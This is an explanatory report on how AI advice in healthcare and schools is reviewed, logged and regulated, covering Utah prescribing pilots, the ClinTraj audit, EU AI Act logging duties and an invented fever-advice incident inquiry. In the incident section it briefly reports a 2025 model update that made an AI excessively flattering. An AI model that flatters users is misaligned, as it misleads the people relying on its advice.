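Some of the company's other measures could not have revealed that fault. For example, automated scoring found that clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but a client whose coach agrees that a friend is to blame may also sound more hopeful.

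The main evidence that the flags work is that clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues conclude that the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns". Whether they do depends on f, the share of all conversations that the software flags:

share of poor conversations flagged = 4f / (4f + 1 − f)

The software catches half of the poor conversations if it flags 20% of all conversations, but only 17% of them if it flags 5%. The paper doesn't report the share that the software flags, how many conversations clinicians read, or how many dangerous messages the real-time monitor missed. Three of its five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises the company and the fifth has research projects with it. They deserve credit for describing faults in the company's own product, but outsiders can't tell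 from the paper how much harm went unnoticed.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first-time prescriptions for acne. Review is heaviest at the start. The table combines the stages in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* with the company's patient numbers from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

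| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100, over at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Up to 500, over at least eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every reported side effect |

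To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The system must also never have missed a hard stop, which is a rule that blocks a prescription when, for example, the patient is pregnant or under 18.

A hundred patients is a small sample for judging safety. When a sample of n cases contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 100 patients that is 3%, and for 500 it is 0.6%. These limits may be tolerable here because the system can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as azelaic acid, but they would be much too high for a drug that can kill.

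In the third stage, a single bad prescription has about a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. It is issued under a physician's licence, but if it isn't sampled, a physician may never read it unless the patient reports a problem or the software escalates the case. Sampling is much more likely to catch a repeated fault. If the same mistake affected 30 patients, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is about 96%. A serious adverse event also returns the whole system to full physician review.

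The total number of reviewed cases can mislead if most of them are of one kind. Another Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. It could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the revised agreement requires 250 for each group of medications. This is a clear improvement, because 240 successful renewals of one type of drug would be little evidence about another type with only ten.

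### Agreement between physicians and the AI

A 95% agreement rate leaves five disagreements in every 100 cases, and these could be trivial or dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic graded its disagreements by medical risk, from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These grades are more useful than a percentage alone, although the company assigned them itself.

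Physicians also disagree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore asks companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, next to a measured rate of disagreement between people. A 5% disagreement rate with the AI is unremarkable if two physicians differ on 8% of acne cases, but deserves investigation if they differ on only 1%. The acne pilot could measure how often physicians differ in its first stage, when two of them judge every case.

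However, those physicians approve a prescription the AI has already written, so some of their agreement may be deference. In a stricter test, they would choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, criticises the state for letting companies set their own benchmarks and deploy first. The state disputes the claim about benchmarks in its FAQ, because companies can propose them but the office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. Bressman also wants regulators to measure risks before deployment. This objection is harder to answer, because the pilots measure many of those risks on real patients. The two approvals in the acne pilot's first stage reduce the danger to those patients but can't remove it. Utah's Medical Board has also raised concerns about how the state supervises its prescribing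 pilots.

Outside auditors also review decision logs. Under the pilot's contract (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), the company must remove patients' identities from individual records before sharing them with auditors. But patients submit a scan of their face from five angles, which is hard to anonymize. If the company leaves out the scans, auditors can check whether the system followed its rules but not whether it judged the acne correctly.

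### What reviewers should rate

A reviewer who checks only the final answer can miss dangerous advice given earlier. For example, an AI system could fail to recommend an urgent drug on the first day of a hospital stay, then correctly diagnose a heart attack by the end. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit, ClinTraj, that measures how often this happens.

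They replayed 300 recorded or written cases, and released the evidence to each AI system in the order in which clinicians could have known it. At each decision point, the system proposed tests, treatments and where the patient should go next. Reviewers gave each proposal two scores:

- Clinical validity runs from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable).
- Potential harm runs from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and takes account of urgent actions that the system left out.

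A decision gets the validity score of its least acceptable part and the harm score of its most dangerous part. Chen and colleagues count a decision with a harm score of 2 or more as potentially unsafe. The scores are separate because an unjustified blood test may be nearly harmless, while a defensible operation can still be risky.

An AI judge scored every decision. Three people with clinical backgrounds also scored each decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. The researchers used this sample to correct the judge's rates.

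| | Chinese hospital | US hospital (MIMIC-IV) | Written cases (ASCENT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 96 | 96 | 108 |
| Acceptable final diagnoses reached through a potentially unsafe decision | 55.2% | 76.2% | 39.6% |
| Acceptable final diagnoses reached through a clinically unacceptable decision | 24.8% | 51.0% | 24.3% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the strongest models ran only on the Chinese cases. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

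Part of the explanation is that longer stays include more decisions, so there are more chances for an unsafe one. About a quarter of the systems' decisions on the Chinese cases were potentially unsafe. If unsafe decisions occurred independently at that rate, 68% of stays with four decisions would include at least one. A long stay can therefore look worse than a short one even if each decision is equally safe, so reviewers should also report the rate per decision.

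The harm was also only potential, since no patient received the advice. A doctor might have caught many of the mistakes.

Omitted urgent actions were the most common failure in the Chinese cases, at 42.0%. Reviewers can easily miss an omission because there is no wrong sentence to notice. They need a list of what the patient should have received, such as the in-person assessment in the fever case. They should also rate the advice before they read the outcome, since knowing that a baby became seriously ill can make the right advice seem more obvious than it was.

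### Disagreement about harm

The AI judge was much less reliable at assessing harm than diagnosis. Its agreement with the physicians' standard was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable and 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the physicians' standard, so more than half of its unsafe ratings would have been wrong even if it had identified every unsafe decision.

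Ten human annotators who rated the same 50 errors also disagreed, with agreement of only 0.16 on whether the potential harm was at least moderate. A hospital that relies on one reviewer may therefore be measuring that person's strictness. Three reviewers cost more, but the hospital can use their disagreements to find where it needs a clearer definition of harm.

Grow Therapy, for example, also uses a model to score safety. The company compares the model's scores with human ratings, but its paper doesn't report how closely they agree. A company that uses such a model mainly to decide what clinicians read can tolerate many false alarms. Before publishing the scores as a measure of safety, it should correct them using human ratings, as Chen and colleagues did.

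### Unsupported statements in AI-written notes

Reviewers of AI-written notes face a different problem, because a note may contain dozens of claims and only one may be false. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, suggest taking a sample of finished hospital records and splitting each note into separate factual statements. A clinician or documentation specialist then compares each statement with the rest of the patient's record and marks it as supported, unsupported or indeterminate:

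unsupported-statement rate = unsupported / (supported + unsupported)

Suppose a sample has 400 statements, of which 368 are supported, 12 are unsupported and 20 are indeterminate. The unsupported rate is 12/380, or 3.2%, if the indeterminate statements are excluded, and 32/400, or 8%, if they are all counted as unsupported. Smith and Judeh recommend reporting indeterminate statements separately, which prevents a hospital from improving its rate by moving difficult cases into that category.

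The rate doesn't measure what a note leaves out. Smith and Judeh describe an invented patient, a 34-year-old woman on oral contraceptives who develops a blood clot in her lung after a long flight. An AI-written summary might read "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation." Both statements are true, so the rate is zero, but the next doctor wouldn't learn about the flight or the contraceptives. Reviewers therefore also need to count important omissions. Smith and Judeh propose these measures without testing them, so reviewers have no normal rate to compare with.

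### What an acceptance proves

A logged acceptance proves only that someone accepted the advice from a particular account at a particular time. That person may have checked the advice carefully, already planned the same treatment, or clicked just to clear the screen.

| Entry in the log | Possible explanations | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance after three seconds | The clinician already had the same plan, or didn't read the advice | Notes and orders from before the advice appeared |
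| Acceptance, followed by a different treatment | The clinician clicked to continue, or the patient's condition changed | Later orders and test results |
| Override with the reason "not relevant" | The advice was wrong, or the clinician was in a hurry | The patient's chart at that time |
| No response | The clinician ignored the advice, or never saw it | Whether the alert appeared on a screen that someone was using |

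Review time is most informative when it is very short. At 240 words a minute, a 160-word draft takes 40 seconds to read, so a doctor who opens and approves it within four seconds almost certainly hasn't read it all. A long time is weaker evidence of care, because the doctor may have left the draft open during a phone call. If a hospital judges staff by review time, some will learn to leave drafts open longer without reading more of them.

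Acceptance is also weak evidence that the advice was safe. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. They also cite a study in which wrong AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. A hospital that reviewed only rejected advice would probably have missed those 67 recommendations, so reviewers should sample accepted advice too.

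Smith and Judeh suggest a direct test of whether reviewers still think for themselves. Reviewers would assess matched standard cases with and without AI support, and the hospital would compare how many important problems they found, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took. If a team finds 45 of 60 problems without the AI but only 33 with it, the AI is probably making the team less watchful. If the score without the AI also falls over the following year, the team may be losing the skill it needs to review the AI. Smith and Judeh want hospitals to use such tests to improve the workflow rather than to rank individuals, which should make staff less likely to game them.

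### What an override proves

An override doesn't prove that the advice was bad. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians ignored the tool's red alerts far more often than the physicians' panel found its output unsafe.

The recorded reason can help if a reviewer can check it. If a nurse dismisses a drug suggestion because "the patient already takes this", the medication list will show whether that was true. Nobody can check "clinical judgement" in the same way. Hospitals should offer specific reasons where they can, and record what the caregiver did instead.

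A specific reason is also more useful to an AI system that continues to advise on the same patient. Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 errors. They stopped each case at the system's first serious mistake, gave it different kinds of feedback and reran the next two decision points. In one version, they told the system only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, they explained the problem, the correct action and the reason for it.

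| Result | Rejection only | Correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The original error was gone at the next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| The error was gone, and the next decision was defensible and not potentially unsafe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Corrections with reasons fixed far more errors, but they were also followed by new problems more often. The extra risk is uncertain, ranging from 2 to 19 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suspect that systems sometimes kept applying a correction after new test results had made it out of date. For example, if a doctor tells the system on Monday to withhold a drug because of a patient's kidney results, the system may still advise against the drug on Tuesday, even if the results have returned to normal.

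A reviewer who closes the case as soon as the original error disappears would miss this. Reading the next few decisions as well would be safer, particularly after new results arrive. The systems in the experiment got no further help, but a doctor on a ward could correct them again.

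## What laws and standards require to be recorded

Companies, hospitals and research teams chose to keep most of the records described so far. Few laws require anyone to record what an AI system advised. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, but they don't apply yet.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

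- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

Article 12 governs how the system is designed. Article 19 requires providers to keep the resulting logs that are under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise.

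A hospital doesn't have to keep logs that only its vendor controls, so a hospital that uses a tool through the vendor's website might have to keep almost none.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research, also lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It finds that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. The report is not binding, and its general statement about shared responsibility doesn't establish which of them should keep a particular log.

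Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, describe these and other duties for hospitals, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

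Six months could be far too short for a tool like NoteAssist, because a missed follow-up on a scan may not lead to a diagnosis for years.

### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets out the purposes logs must serve, but it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the results. The article has no equivalent list for systems used in clinics or classrooms.

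The wording of the article therefore doesn't settle whether a provider must log the parent's question and the assistant's answer. A provider could log only software errors, version changes and security alarms, and argue that this serves all three purposes. A regulator could reply that nobody can monitor a triage tool without seeing its advice, and would have the better argument, since bad advice is the main danger of such a tool. England's school standards are only guidance, but they specifically call for products to record pupils' prompts and the responses.

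Article 12 also doesn't mention overrides or what happened to the patient. A log could satisfy it and still lack most of the nine fields in a MedLog record.

### Which tools count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use.

The product rule covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this includes most AI medical devices, such as software for diagnostic imaging or clinical decision support. The rule may not cover some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. It also may not cover a feature that only adds convenience or saves time, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

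The rule about uses depends on a list in Annex III of the Act. In education, the list covers AI that:

- decides who gets a place at a school or college
- evaluates learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assesses what level of education someone should receive
- watches for cheating in tests.

The same annex includes systems that triage emergency patients and those that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for health services.

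Essay-scoring software like that used in Massachusetts would clearly be high-risk in the EU. Tutoria is a harder case because it drafts comments that a teacher can rewrite, so a provider might argue that it only prepares the teacher's own assessment. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before the product goes on sale and show the documentation to the authorities on request.

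Spominko AI, the Slovenian charity's chatbot, answers general questions and is probably not high-risk. Dennstädt and colleagues say symptom checkers on hospital websites also belong in a lighter category, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. But they class patient triage algorithms as high-risk, and the assistant in the fever case both checked symptoms and triaged. Whether it was high-risk would depend largely on its provider's declared purpose and its class under medical device law. A symptom checker that gives advice about a particular child could well need an independent assessment, which would make it high-risk.

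These rules mostly don't cover family caregivers. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a daughter who asks a chatbot about her father's sleep has no duty to keep a log. The provider of a general chatbot with no declared medical purpose has no duty under Article 12 either.

The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It has a new power to order a company to retain data that the Office needs to check compliance with the Act. This could help a little, but an order can't recover a conversation that the company has already deleted.

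### The new dates, and whether medical devices have their own route

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, which include education tools, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for regulated products, which include medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows both new dates above the text. Some recent guides give the wrong date, including one by Dennstädt and colleagues, published in June 2026, which advises hospitals to prepare for August 2026.

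Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of that system until then. A decision support tool first sold in July 2028 could therefore still be on sale in 2031 without the logs that Article 12 requires. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for state schools and public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exception is less clear for tools built on language models, which providers update often. I expect providers and regulators to disagree about whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change in design.

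Manufacturers of medical devices that use AI must currently follow both the AI Act and medical device law. The European Parliament had proposed applying the AI Act's requirements to these devices only through medical device law, but the final text did this for machinery but not for medical devices.

Under the amending regulation, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. The Commission could therefore narrow a manufacturer's logging duties under Articles 12 and 19. The hospital would still have to keep any logs it controls, because that duty is in Article 26, which the Commission can't limit this way.

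A separate reform of medical device law could change more, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept this proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament would vote in December. According to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, the member states adopted their own position on 8 December 2026. The association, which represents German companies that earn money from independent testing, warns that the reform would weaken safety requirements for AI. The August 2028 date stands until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

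### Two draft standards for the missing detail

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European standard connects the technical groundwork in the international one to the AI Act. Companies don't have to follow either. But once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that companies following it have met the corresponding legal requirements.

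In ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can contain a time, the source of the entry, the type of event, content such as inputs and outputs, and a severity level. The draft gives a user's override as an example of an event type, which would avoid MedLog's problem of hospitals storing overrides in different fields. Events that can trigger an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of drift in the model's performance, and human interventions.

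Providers choose which of these events to log according to risk, which has the same weakness as saving details only for calls that seem dangerous. But the draft requires them to explain and justify their choice in the technical documentation, so an auditor could at least challenge it.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises what the draft requires a log to contain. Much of it concerns failures, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The fever assistant would have produced none of these, because the software ran correctly even though its advice was wrong.

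The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, goes further. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so a provider could record that a monitoring tool received worsening blood results and gave no alarm, a kind of failure that ordinary alert logs miss.

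However, the draft defines traceability narrowly. The logs need only let a provider or regulator verify that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs of the fever case could show both without recording what the assistant told the parent.

Smith reports that in June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 was in final draft and 18229-1 had just gone out for comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a German project page, now lists the international standard as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but the German version is still listed as a final draft. CEN forecasts that 18229-1 will be published on 30 May 2027, which would give providers of education tools about six months to adapt before their duties begin.

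### The United States

No single US federal law requires hospitals or schools to log AI advice. Several health rules come close, but each has a different purpose.

The best-known requirement is the audit controls standard in the HIPAA Security Rule. It requires health care providers, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in computer systems that hold electronic health information. Organisations mainly use these records to find out who looked at or changed a patient's data. If a hospital sends a patient's notes to a language model, it should be able to trace that activity too. But the rule doesn't mention the model's version, instructions or answer, so a hospital could comply and still not know what the model advised. HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain documents, such as security policies, for six years, but sets no specific period for audit logs. It usually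 doesn't apply to a chatbot that a parent uses independently of any clinic or insurer.

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to health professionals and let them independently review the basis for each one, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or certain signals. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its inputs, how its algorithm works and the evidence behind it, and that they tell the clinician about relevant missing data. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, since a clinician may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that advises patients or family caregivers doesn't qualify.

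This rule covers what a clinician can see when making a decision, and it doesn't require anyone to save a copy. It is also harder to satisfy with a language model than it looks, because the reasons the model gives may not be the ones that produced its advice. If they aren't, a clinician who reviews them can still usefully check whether the advice is plausible, but can't review its actual basis.

A third set of rules covers health records software that the federal government certifies. Under a 2024 rule, developers must give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data and how well it performed in tests. Like a model card, these facts describe the tool and not any particular piece of advice. The rule also requires something much closer to a decision record, but only for alerts based on fixed clinical rules and not for predictive tools,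 which include most modern AI. The software must let users comment on these alerts and must be able to export the comments with the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. In December 2025, the government proposed to drop the list of 31 facts as part of a wider deregulation, so hospitals that want this information should require it in their contracts instead of relying on certification.

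In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It encourages hospitals to monitor AI tools after deployment and to report safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them. The guidance doesn't specify which fields to store for each use of a model, so a hospital could follow it with a good dashboard and a reporting form and still have no record of the advice a tool gave for a particular patient.

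### Records and rights to an explanation

A duty to keep a log doesn't give the patient or pupil a right to read it. Article 86 of the AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

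Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, although Dennstädt and colleagues present it as a general duty of hospitals. A student whom a university rejected with the help of an AI system could ask for an explanation, but a patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device generally could not, unless the device also had a listed use such as emergency triage. In the case of the baby's parents, the clinic could also argue that its assistant gave advice and the parents made the decision.

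The right to an explanation can also outlast the log. Suppose a college rejects a student in March, deletes the log in October and receives a request for an explanation in November. It still has to explain the decision, but only from the student's file and staff memories. Even an honest explanation could then be wrong about what the system did. It is sensible to keep the log for as long as someone could reasonably ask about the decision.

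The EU postponed part of the Act, but not Article 86. That article depends on systems being classified as high-risk, which starts in December 2027, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

Privacy law may help people more in the meantime. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, which could include a stored question about their health. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this right extends to information from access logs about when and why staff consulted someone's data, though usually not to the staff's names. In the US, HIPAA gives patients access to records that a provider uses to make decisions about them, which could arguably include a saved AI recommendation that influenced a doctor. Neither right helps if nobody saved the advice. Product liability rules may separately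 affect what a company has to disclose in court.

The table covers the main rules and draft standards. "No set period" means the rule itself doesn't give one, though other laws on medical or school records might.

| Rule | Who is bound | What is recorded | How long it is kept | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, with no fixed fields for health or education | At least six months | The provider, and authorities on request |
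| AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The automatic logs under their control | At least six months | The deployer, and authorities on request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most systems listed in Annex III | Nothing; the deployer gives an explanation | No set period | The person affected by the decision |
| Draft standards ISO/IEC 24970 and 18229-1 | Companies that choose to follow them | Events chosen according to risk | For irreversible harm, until someone can identify and attribute it | People with permission, including some third parties |
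| HIPAA audit controls | US health care providers, insurers and their contractors | Activity in systems that hold electronic health information | No set period for logs; six years for required documents | The organisation's reviewers and federal investigators |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Nobody directly; it explains which software is exempt from device rules | Nothing; the software shows the basis for its advice | No set period | The health professional using the software |
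| US certification rule of 2024 | Developers of certified health records software | Facts about predictive tools; users' feedback on rule-based alerts | No set period | Users for the facts; selected users for the feedback |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Nobody; hospitals can adopt it | Monitoring results and safety reports | No set period | Hospital staff, and outside safety bodies for confidential reports |

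## Investigating harmful advice and assigning responsibility

In the invented fever case, the clinic's assistant tells the parent to wait until morning. Two days later, the clinic learns that the baby is in hospital. It has to find out what went wrong and whether other babies are in danger, and decide what to tell the family. The details of the inquiry below are also invented.

### The inquiry into the fever advice

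The clinic should first stop the assistant from answering questions about fever in young babies, because the fault may still be active. It should then suspend routine deletion of any record that might be relevant to the investigation, and ask the vendor and the model's provider to do the same.

Delays in reporting can hinder an investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers can arrange for it to store nothing. *Analysis of incident reports in information systems for patient safety management* (Caroccini, Gonçalves and Bohomol, 2026) examined a Brazilian reporting system in which 49.4% of reports came more than 30 days after the event. If the fever case had been reported that late, the provider might already have deleted its copy.

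Next, the clinic builds a timeline from several organisations' records:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 01:30 | The vendor releases a rebuilt guideline index | Vendor's audit trail |
| Wednesday 02:10 | The parent asks about the fever, and the assistant advises waiting | Clinic's decision record |
| Wednesday 02:11 | The reply reaches the parent's phone | App's delivery log |
| Wednesday 06:55 | The parent calls an ambulance | Parent's phone |
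| Wednesday 07:45 | The hospital admits the baby | Hospital record |
| Friday 10:00 | The clinic links the admission to the advice | Clinic's decision record |

These records establish the order of events and the wording of the advice, but they don't show whether the parent read the reply at 02:11 or how the baby was during the next four and a half hours. Only the parent can describe that, so investigators should interview the parent early, before showing them the correct guideline, because people find it hard to recall what they thought before they knew the outcome.

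The decision record identifies the model version and the guideline index. According to the vendor's audit trail, an engineer had rebuilt that index two days before the call, and the rebuild dropped the age labels that the search software used to choose passages. The clinic's medical lead approved the release after a 40-question test that included no questions about babies under three months. The trail doesn't show why nobody included such a question or whether the lead noticed the gap, so investigators need to interview the engineer and the lead.

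The vendor had also shortened the assistant's standing instructions a week earlier, and changes can do harm in combination. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote afterwards that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may together have contributed to the problem. The investigators therefore replay the parent's question 50 times with each combination of old and new components. The table shows how many runs advised waiting.

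| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old index | 3 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| New index | 44 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The index accounts for nearly all the difference. The search software finds the correct passage for babies under three months when it uses the old index.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They wrote their framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, but it fits the fever case well:

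| Kind of cause | In the fever case | Records that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor: a fault in design or development | The rebuild dropped the age labels | Change logs, and the search software's own inputs and outputs |
| Contextual factor: a problem with the task, tools or information in this use | The model received a passage about older infants | The full prompt, including retrieved text |
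| Cognitive error: a failure to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model did not apply the baby's age to the passage | The answer, any visible reasoning, and replays |

"Cognitive error" here describes the model's behaviour without implying that it has a human-like mind. The framework is useful mainly because each cause has a different remedy. The vendor can restore the labels and test the search results, but a model that overlooks a baby's age could make the same mistake with another passage.

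### Finding and telling other families

The clinic searches its records for questions about babies under three months with a temperature of 38°C or higher.

| Period | Questions | Advice to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before the rebuild | 200 | 14 (7%) |
| From the rebuild until the clinic stopped the assistant | 30 | 24 (80%) |

The bad advice predated the rebuild but became much more common after it. If the clinic only restored the old index, about one such family in 14 would still get dangerous advice. The clinic therefore adds a fixed rule, outside the model, that sends every such family for an in-person assessment, then reruns all 230 questions before turning the assistant back on.

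The search misses any parent who wrote that a baby was "burning up" without giving a temperature. The clinic can find some of these families by looking up the babies' dates of birth, but a clinician will have to read the messages and judge which babies might have been at risk.

Staff should ring the other 37 families at once, without waiting for the replays, because some of the babies may still be ill. The records show what the assistant told each family, but not whether the baby is well. *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* describes Australian and Canadian national guidance on such conversations with families. Under the Canadian guidelines, professionals should explain what happened and what the investigation will do next, and some expenses can be reimbursed without an admission of legal liability.

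### Whether the advice caused the harm

Investigators need to consider three questions separately: whether the passage produced the advice, whether the advice caused the delay, and whether the delay caused the harm. The assistant's records are good evidence on the first question, weaker evidence on the second and almost no evidence on the third.

With the current instructions, the assistant advised waiting in 92% of runs with the wrong passage and in 8% with the right one. If the right passage never turned safe advice into dangerous advice, the share of the dangerous answers that the wrong passage caused is:

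(0.92 − 0.08) / 0.92 ≈ 0.91

There is therefore about a 91% chance that this parent would have received safe advice if the search had worked.

Whether the advice caused the delay depends on what the parent would otherwise have done. Someone should have examined the baby by about 04:10, more than three and a half hours before the hospital admission. The parent may believe that they would have left at once, and other families' records can help test this. Suppose 170 of the 200 families who asked before the rebuild had their baby examined within two hours, compared with 9 of the 30 who asked afterwards. Families didn't know about the rebuild, so the two groups are probably similar, and the advice is the likely reason for the gap. Because this evidence is about families in general, investigators would still need to ask this parent about that night.

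Paediatricians would judge whether the delay caused the harm by looking at the hospital's notes and test results and estimating how far the infection had progressed by 04:10. A delay of three and a half hours could matter a great deal if the baby had a fast-moving bacterial infection, but earlier care might have changed nothing if the illness was viral. The clinic should ask for at least two independent opinions, and it needn't tell the doctors that an AI system was involved.

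Suppose the investigators estimate a 91% chance that the passage caused the advice, an 80% chance that the advice then caused the delay, and a 60% chance that the delay then caused the harm. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of the whole chain is only 44%. Reporting the three figures separately is better because it shows readers that the greatest doubt is medical, about whether the delay caused the harm.

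### Why many incidents go unreported

In the US, reports of problems with medical devices go into MAUDE, the Food and Drug Administration's public database. According to *From model failure to system harm*, 16% of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning described actual harm and 4% described near misses. The paper also cites a study in which 43 of 903 authorised AI devices had been recalled. These figures don't show how often AI devices hurt people, because many events never reach the database and nobody counts how often staff use each device.

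Healthcare facilities file only about 0.5% of MAUDE reports, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, which suggests that unclear reporting routes and a lack of awareness may discourage healthcare providers from reporting. Bad advice is also hard to recognise as a device problem. The doctors who admitted the baby would see an infection and might never learn that the parent had consulted an assistant first.

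The reports that do arrive often lack information an investigator needs. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found missing, vague and misleading entries in MAUDE, and no information about the data developers had used to train and test the models. The coding system is another obstacle. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* lists a single top-level category that covers problems with both ordinary programs and AI systems, so a search at that level can't separate a bad prediction from a software crash.

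Automated monitors detect only some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors would probably be less likely to detect the fever advice, because the software was running normally.

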